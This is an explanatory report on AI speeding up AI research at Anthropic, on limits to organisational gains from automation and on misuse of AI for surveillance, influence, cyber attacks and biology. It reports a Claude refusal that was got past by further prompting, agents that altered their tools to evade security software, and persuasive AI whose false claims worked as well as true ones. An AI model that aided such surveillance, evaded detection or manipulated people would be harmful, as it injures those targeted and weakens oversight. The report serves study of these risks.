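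McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious one for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly. But withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot judge how many of the redactions that reason justifies. thezvi would like Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

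Readers can judge the benchmark estimate for themselves, but for AI's share they have to trust METR more than METR itself considers ideal. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. METR's team also disagreed among themselves. thezvi takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, which may be too generous.

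There is some reason to trust METR's result because, according to thezvi, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic had conflicting interests in reporting rapid progress. The report came out two weeks before the company's shares began trading and may have appealed to investors, but it also suggested that Anthropic had already reached a threshold at which it had promised to take costly precautions.

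### Why staff feel 12 times as productive

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured. In March 2026, 130 research staff gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news' summary of Favaro and Clark's essay. By October, users of the most capable internal model put the figure at about 12 times in informal polls on Slack, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

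METR considered the October polls very weak evidence. People put little effort into their answers and had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI. The guess is especially misleading for work they would not otherwise have done. For example, an engineer might use Claude to build a chart of training errors in one hour and report a 16-fold gain because the chart would have taken 16 hours by hand. If she would never have spent two working days on it, the company has gained a chart but has not saved 15 hours of her time.

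METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic's use of a survey. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence.

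Even if people accurately report large gains in their own productivity, AI progress could be speeding up much less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast makes AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, which also require compute for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

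The same reasoning can bring a 12-fold gain down to roughly what METR found. Suppose AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at 80% of her work and does nothing for the other 20%, such as choosing the next experiment. Her work as a whole then goes 3.75 times as fast:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/12) = 3.75

Suppose also that labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and that compute grows no faster than before. The search for algorithms then speeds up only by the square root of 3.75, or about 1.9. If algorithms provide 70% of progress and the rest continues at its old pace, the overall speed-up is:

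0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 ≈ 1.6

This matches the factor of 1.6 that METR's 80% implies for AI. The two sets of numbers are therefore consistent, but the match doesn't prove METR right, because the shares are only plausible guesses. If AI also made the remaining 20% of her work 12 times as fast, the overall speed-up would be about 2.7.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain per researcher from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic, without relying on impressions. He argues that if each line is as useful as it used to be, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. In a simple model of this type, an eightfold rise in code multiplies output by 8^s, where s is the weight of code in research. Output doubles if s is one third and rises by about half if s is one fifth.

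Other METR researchers disagree with his assumptions, the weakest of which is the one about quality. If only half of the extra code were useful, useful merged code would have risen 4.5-fold, and output would rise by about 65% with s at one third. His estimate is also for a researcher's output, and compute and other limits would make the effect on AI progress smaller still.

### Is the gain confined to tests?

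METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks with results that software or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Reinforcement learning works best on checkable tasks, so models may improve fastest on the work that an index can measure.

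Naam found that OpenAI's systems improved only slowly on real research tasks between June and October 2026, which supports this doubt. This finding and METR's can both be true, since they concern different companies. But if the acceleration were mostly confined to tests, one would also see rapid gains on well-specified tasks and slow gains on real research.

However, training a frontier model includes a lot of well-specified work, and doing that work faster could speed up development even if AI's judgement hardly improved.

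Counting discoveries would avoid some of the problems with tests, since a new algorithm is better evidence of useful research than a high test score. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records to examine whether language models had made discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms more frequent. But the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking for them, and public records leave out whatever companies keep secret. At Anthropic, the clearest evidence of acceleration came from models it had not released.

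METR's figure could also be too low. If the newest models are taking over more of the research, the pace at the end of October was probably above the average for the year. Whether faster progress would lead to still faster progress depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic has tied precautions to the speed-up. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions, which date from the policy's July 2026 version. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase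 must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal, and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, by the time it reaches the threshold. Early precautions make sense because faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps build the next one.

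In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. By the first week of November, it said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the twofold threshold.

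METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had previously pointed out that the February report overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

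Cotra concludes from the public evidence that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The threshold's wording supports her, because it requires only that Anthropic expect a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause. METR's estimate of an increase by a factor of about two, most of it due to AI, seems to meet both conditions.

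The policy can be read more strictly, though. It refers to overall capabilities, whereas METR measured well-specified tasks. It also refers to the fastest sustained rate, whereas METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had kept up a pace 20% above that average for part of the period, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. These doubts are reasonable, but the threshold can't serve as an early warning if the company waits until every doubt is gone.

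Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. McCandlish, who is also the company's responsible scaling officer, promised on 5 November to publish its analysis within weeks, including where Anthropic stands against the policy and what new security measures it is taking.

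## How much can organisations gain while people still set the direction?

In the directed-automation scenario, people keep part of the work, and that part limits what an organisation can gain from automating the rest. Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the size of the limit:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time people used to spend on it, and s is how many times faster AI does that share.

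| Share automated (p) | Speed on that share (s) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Unlimited | 5 |
| 95% | 10 times as fast | 6.9 |
| 95% | Unlimited | 20 |

If AI automates 80% of the work, the remaining 20% still takes people as long as before, so even instant AI makes the whole only five times as fast. If AI automates 95% and does that share ten times as fast, people's work takes 5% of the original time and AI's takes 9.5%. The total is 14.5% of the original time, or about 6.9 times as fast.

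Faster AI helps a lot at first, but the gains shrink. If 95% of the work is automated, raising the AI's speed from 10 to 20 times that of people raises the overall speedup from 6.9 to 10.3 times. At 100 times human speed, the overall speedup is 16.8 times. Doubling the AI's speed again would raise that only to 18.3, while halving the share of work done by people would raise it to 28.8. At that point, an organisation gains more from finding and automating work its people still do by hand than from buying a faster model.

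### The company of 100 people

In their essay for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark suggest that 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000 if each employee had a "pyramid of agents" under them. That would require human work per unit of output to fall to 1% or 0.1% of what it was. A 40-hour job could then take no more than 24 minutes of a person's attention in the first case and 2.4 minutes in the second. With today's models, they put the figure at the work of 1,000 people, which would allow four hours.

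Any human task that grows with output soon uses up those minutes. Suppose an engineer used to spend 10% of her time reviewing colleagues' code. If AI took over everything else and she reviewed each change as carefully as before, output could rise at most tenfold. A hundredfold rise would leave her a tenth of the time for each change. A thousandfold rise would leave a hundredth, so in practice people would read one change in a hundred and agents would check the rest. The company would also have to delegate most customer complaints, contract negotiations, payment approvals and security checks, or arrange its business so that they no longer arise.

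Setting direction is different, because one decision can put ten agents to work or ten thousand. People can therefore keep doing it as the number of agents grows, although a bad decision then wastes more work. Large organisations also spend a lot of effort managing themselves. A company of 100 has 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues, and one of 10,000 has about 50 million. Much of the work in the larger company is necessary only because it has so many people, and a small company with agents could skip some of it. This is probably the best argument for the claim.

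Even a company that raised its output per person a hundredfold would not finish each project a hundred times faster. A project might need eight weeks of programming, followed by two weeks in which a customer tries out the result. If AI does the programming in an afternoon, the project takes about two weeks, which is five times as fast. But the programmer has little to do during the trial, so she can run dozens of such projects at once, and her output may rise far more than fivefold. In AI development, output per person is a poor guide to how fast the models improve, because a three-month training run takes three months however few people oversee it.

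### Where the work piles up

Anthropic has other bottlenecks besides code review. Its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Anthropic doesn't publish how long changes wait for review or how closely people read them, and the best figures on this come from another company.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so conditions were close to ideal.

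| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

Output per developer rose 2.09-fold among the 564 developers with at least three active months. Developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But part of the rise may not have been due to AI. When He and colleagues compared each developer with others in the same month, their more cautious estimate was a 1.46-fold rise, and two stricter methods gave even smaller estimates. The gain was about 44% in newer code and 12% in code from before 2022, though the latter could have been chance.

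The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, with only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share with a human comment fell from about two fifths to about a fifth, but the number with one rose by roughly two thirds, about as much as the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore did about as much careful reading as before, and most of the additional code was approved without comment or got no human review. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

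This had no obvious effect on quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to more bug fixes in the following two weeks. However, these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that is hard to build on. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

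The pattern is similar but less uniform in publicly visible AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI throughout the period, and the rate for those with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

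The people who submit AI-assisted changes to open-source projects are often not those who know the code best. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that two thirds of AI-assisted pull requests came from contributors without ownership of the code. Most AI-assisted pull requests closed without any explicit review.

### From more code to more software

Review is one step in turning code into a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several of these steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software. They matched each developer who took up AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code as their matches. They also made 180% more commits, which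 are sets of changes saved together, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

Their explanation is a chain in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human effort, such as review or design. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces more by this factor:

gain = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

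The weight θ is the percentage by which output rises when the previous stage delivers 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort. Code cannot make up for it at all when σ is zero, and can do so without limit when σ is above one. Demirer and colleagues estimate a σ of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, 2.8 times as much code raises the next stage's output by 24%, nearly all of the 26% gain that an unlimited amount of code would bring.

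The gain is larger under Amdahl's law, where unlimited speed on half the work would double output, because people can spend the time they save on whatever still needs doing. The formula for the chain fixes human effort at every later stage, which Demirer and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The difference between 26% and a doubling therefore gives a rough idea of what an organisation gains if its programmers become reviewers, testers and designers.

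More new apps appeared on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, but their total use in the first three months did not grow, and a larger share of them had hardly any users. Downloads and user reviews did not rise along with releases, according to a summary by MIT's Sloan business school. It is unclear from the study whether the extra apps are poor or people need time to discover them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use. That is a large omission for AI development, because a tool that helps Anthropic train a model can be valuable without having any customers.

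These results make the claim about companies of 100 people look very optimistic. In He and colleagues' study, 100 developers produced as many pull requests as about 209 did before, or 146 on the cautious estimate. Measured by releases, 100 of the GitHub developers did the work of 130. Better models have come out since, and a company built around agents from the start may do better than an old one that adds them. Six in ten small businesses that use AI say they produce more without adding staff, according to PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*. But none of these sources measured even a tenfold gain in finished work across a whole company.

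### Removing one bottleneck and meeting the next

The simplest way to relieve reviewers is to have AI review the code too. In Anthropic's test, Claude would have caught a third of past claude.ai bugs, and the company's engineers had missed all of those. This is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer but poor evidence for removing the human one, because the test doesn't show how many bugs people catch that Claude would miss.

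A company can also sort changes by risk. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go in without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. A correction to a help page might need no reviewer, while a change to the payment system might need two. AI can also help developers respond to reviewers' comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes a study in which developers at Google used machine-generated edits to address 7.5% of these comments, a share that could still grow a lot.

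If these measures work, something else will limit organisations' gains, possibly computing infrastructure. GitHub recorded about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, and Anthropic notes that the surge is straining shared systems.

Cost is another barrier. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The higher figure is roughly $19 per pull request. At that price, a developer who produced 100 times her original output would spend about $41,000 a month, probably more than her salary. Prices for a given level of capability have been falling quickly, so this barrier may not last. But FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that operating costs already restrict the use of AI at several companies surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey.

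The need for people to understand the work may be the hardest limit to remove. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for reasons they can't see, and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. People who don't understand a system cannot set a sensible direction for it, even if they have full formal authority. An organisation could reach very high output per person by letting its staff understand less and less, but their control over the work would then be mainly formal.

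### If capability froze today

In the stall scenario, organisations would be limited to models like today's, which most have hardly begun to use. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and about 14% in retail.

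Firms that use AI also tend to use it in limited ways. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a more detailed Census survey. Of the firms that used AI, 57% had it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing. If 18% of firms use AI and 43% of those use it in more than three functions, only about one firm in thirteen uses it that widely. Two thirds of the AI-using firms in the survey used it only to help people with their tasks, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. About nine in ten businesses did not answer the survey, so the exact figures are uncertain.

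Other surveys find much wider use. *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), from the Japanese technology site @IT, reports that executives at 69% of about 6,000 firms in four countries said their company used AI, and 78% in the United States. Part of the difference comes from the questions. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that the Census asks one general question, while the European Union's survey lists eight specific technologies, which reminds people of uses they might forget. Employees may also use AI at companies that haven't adopted it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

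The surveys are more consistent on how little has changed so far. In the four-country survey, 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on productivity between 2023 and 2025, and on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through its training programme, 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully built it into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

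Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, based on McKinsey's survey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. By type of work, the figure was 12% in IT and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

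So AI use would keep spreading for years after a freeze. In the Census data, 18% of firms used AI in April 2026, and firms' plans implied that 22% would by the autumn. If use kept growing by four percentage points every six months, half of American firms would be using AI by the spring of 2030. If growth instead followed an S-curve through the same two points, firms would reach that share a year earlier.

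*AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most firms without AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. Some of them are surely right, at least for now. If AI makes a fifth of a company's work three times as fast, Amdahl's law gives a total gain of only 15%, and AI may not be able to speed up even a fifth of a roofing firm's work. Other firms lack knowledge or confidence. *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (MHL News) describes a survey of workers at small businesses in which 47% named privacy or security as a barrier and 41% named a lack of skills. Only about one in ten had been offered formal training.

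Firms that already use AI would probably also get more out of the same models. In He and colleagues' study, developers produced 1.5 times as much as before after three months with AI tools and twice as much after nine. The models also improved during those months, so He and colleagues could not separate the effect of practice from that of better technology. A freeze would settle that question and spare companies from redesigning their procedures for every new model. Cheaper computing could also make agents worthwhile for jobs where they are now too expensive.

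Physical trials would limit the gains whether or not AI capability stalled. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, including seven for human trials and official approval. If AI eliminated the other three years, the drug would arrive about 1.4 times as fast. AI could achieve more by choosing better drugs to test. If two candidates in ten succeeded instead of one, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines, though no sooner. Anthropic also expects more intelligent AI to make the trials themselves more productive, but doesn't estimate by how much.

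Legal limits are different because people can change them. Many laws require a qualified person to approve a prescription, a building plan or a company's accounts. These laws protect the public only if that person has time to check properly, and two and a half minutes is too short for what used to be a week's work. Legislatures could let AI do some of the checking, but they would first have to decide who is liable for mistakes, and courts would need cases to work out what the new rules mean.

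In *The Capitalist's Conscience*, the newsletter writer saanyaojha worries that society will fall further behind every month in understanding and governing AI if laboratories speed up and institutions do not. A stall would give institutions a chance to catch up, and Favaro and Clark think it would leave governments more time to adapt than the other two scenarios. Some institutions would still struggle to keep up, because Mythos Preview has already found software flaws faster than people can patch them and would continue to do so even if it became no more capable.

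## What misuse does automation under human direction make possible?

AI that lets a small organisation do more work also lets a small group do more harm. In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark give two examples for the directed-automation scenario. Governments could watch whole populations, and influence operations could tailor manipulation to each individual at a scale no human team could match. Cyber attacks and biological weapons raise a similar worry.

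Large harmful projects used to need many skilled people, and the organisers had to find, pay and keep them. Any of these people could also refuse to take part or go to a journalist. Suppose each participant independently has a 2% chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is then 0.98^n for n participants, or about 13% for 100 people and 90% for five. Real organisers pick people they trust, and one refusal can encourage others, so these numbers are only an illustration. But replacing 95 of the 100 people with software saves their salaries and also removes 95 people who might refuse or expose the project.

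AI models can refuse too, and developers train them to. But a user can reword a refused request as often as he likes, and no developer can ban someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computers.

Much of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases and can report only misuse it detects on its own service. In the cyber cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them, while AI did an increasing share of the work in between. This division of labour matches the directed-automation scenario. However, more autonomy did not always mean more damage, and in several of the most serious breaches a person directed every step.

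### Surveillance

Collecting messages is much easier than reading them. If 20 million people each send 20 messages a day, a government that intercepts them all has 400 million to read each day. If an analyst can read 2,000 a day, the government would need 200,000 analysts. A language model can read the messages first and pass on only those that match what the government is looking for.

The documented case closest to surveillance of a whole population is in Mali. One consultant working for the national security authorities used Claude to build an interception system that could cover all the country's mobile operators and produce dossiers on individuals. Claude helped write the software but did not analyse the dossiers.

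Anthropic found that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its targets included Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and private citizens. Another operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, spoke no Arabic but spent several days using Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria. An Iranian unit had Claude go through hundreds of thousands of social media posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

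Claude's refusals helped only sometimes. It refused to write one Chinese user's weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it wrote guidance naming ten private citizens for the authorities to "control". In another case, it complied over many sessions.

Nearly all the operations targeted dissidents and diaspora communities that these governments had been watching for years. So far, the evidence mostly shows AI making existing surveillance cheaper. Extending it to everyone would take more computing power and better access to data, but not necessarily a better model.

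### Influence

The strongest experimental evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered their plans in advance. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a person or an AI model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the change in agreement relative to that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

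| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them trained for another eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but they were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

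The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It answered almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. An operator who doesn't care about the truth can therefore lie without losing much persuasiveness or raising much more suspicion.

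In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

But the effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect and the effects on donations were no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to be in a paid study, whereas somebody who gets a political message from a stranger can ignore it. The experiments also provide little evidence about Favaro and Clark's worry about manipulation tailored to the individual, since the AI outperformed the human persuaders by supplying a lot of information.

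Reaching an audience has been the harder part for real campaigns. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, backed by more than 250 fake commenting accounts. Few real people responded. A Turkish company built a platform with about a thousand fake accounts and used millions of voter records to profile all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that its content had spread into real communities.

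The operations with the widest reach already had an audience. One broadcast daily through a radio station in the Central African Republic, and others supplied Russian state media. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly describes operators who typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts. These reports may underestimate the danger because a company is most likely to describe the campaigns it caught, some before they could build a following. Still, making text easier to produce has clearly not been enough to create mass influence.

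### Cyber attack and defence

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and that investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had seen criminals, political activists and spies direct AI agents in the same way. One member of a criminal group stole login credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software detected its tools, AI agents altered them automatically. Anthropic writes that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators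 a year earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measures this ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's ranges. This is good evidence that a model can carry out a long attack without a person planning each step, but weaker evidence that it could succeed against a well-defended company, where security staff may notice the intruder and respond.

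Defenders can use the same abilities. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. The project uncovered more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in another version with an earlier Claude model.

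Anthropic also searched for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Reviewers, almost all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real and 62% were serious. Patching the flaws took much longer than finding them. The table's May count comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and its November count comes from Anthropic (2026).

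| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog alone. The true backlog is probably smaller. Some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the reports will be wrong because many went out without outside review.

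By November, Claude models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Reviewers could not keep up, and most of the findings have not reached maintainers. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's records, found 18 cases in which developers had patched a flaw before Anthropic told them about it, which suggests that attackers could also find these flaws independently.

Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers can patch theirs. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had to handle reports from strangers on top of many poor AI-written ones, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. More paid maintainers would therefore help defenders at least as much as a model that finds more flaws.

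### Biological harm

Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as information. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with the practical part. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with the safety filters turned off.

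Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI group also got further on average, with a larger share reaching each of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked except one.

The trial cannot rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

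The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so the tasks were easier than a real attempt. Hands-on skill still mattered a great deal in 2025, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody do a procedure teaches more than reading about it.

These results are weak evidence about the danger from trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. Models have also improved considerably since then, so a developer cannot use the trial to show that a model from late 2026 is safe.

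### Concentration of power

AI could also make leaders much less dependent on the people who work for them. Governments need soldiers, officials and engineers, and companies need staff. These workers can strike, resign, leak documents or disobey orders, so leaders have to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI did most of the work, leaders would need the consent of far fewer people. A government that got most of its income from automated companies would also rely less on its citizens' work and taxes.

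The radio operation in the Central African Republic shows the effort leaders now put into securing loyalty. Anthropic found that the Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. He also had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. If AI could produce the entire programme, he would not need the staff or their loyalty.

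Hackenburg and colleagues argue that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in two ways. Governments, companies and campaigns with the most money could buy the best systems and use them in place of professional persuaders. Even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models argue for. Those companies already reach hundreds of millions of people every week through general-purpose chatbots, an audience that fake news sites lack.

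One objection is that cheap AI also strengthens the opposition. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals. This objection is strong if the activists can use models about as capable as their opponents'. It is less convincing if a company or government keeps its best systems to itself, and persuasion is of little use against someone who controls the police.

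Another objection is that leaders would still need people to guard buildings, repair power lines and run data centres. With fewer people left, each would also be harder to replace. An engineer who walks out of a team of five does more damage than one who walks out of a department of 500. But five people are easier to select, reward and watch than 500, so leaders may still face less risk of refusal with a smaller staff.

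AI systems might also refuse to help. Claude refused the radio operator's request to name real people as militants so that the authorities would act against them. Such refusals are a weaker protection against the company that trains the model than against its customers. Customers cannot change the model's training, but the company's staff could remove the refusals if its leaders told them to. The need for staff to agree is therefore an important safeguard, and automating AI development could reduce the number of people who must agree.

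### What would remain if progress stalled

Most of the misuse described here did not involve the most capable models. Only one case in Anthropic's report involved its Mythos or Fable models, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities, not to attack or spy on anyone. Surveillance and cybercrime at the level of 2026 would therefore continue in a stall and probably spread as more governments and criminals learned to use existing systems.

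A stall would eventually favour defenders against cyber attacks. A model that no longer improves can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program, and developers could use the same model to check new code before releasing it. But until they had fixed the flaws in existing code, attackers could use a comparable model to find those that remained.

Influence operations would not need better models either. Existing models can already persuade people, but the operators would have to get people to talk to the AI for long enough. They might also need people to come back repeatedly, since the effect of one conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues have not tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

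Biological risk depends more on further progress, especially on whether AI can make up for a novice's lack of practical skill. The models of late 2026 may already do this better than those in the trial.

AI would need to improve the most before leaders could stop depending on other people. Today's agents still need people to notice when a project is failing, so if leaders dismissed most of their staff now, much of the work would soon stop.

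## When would AI that improves AI keep accelerating by itself?

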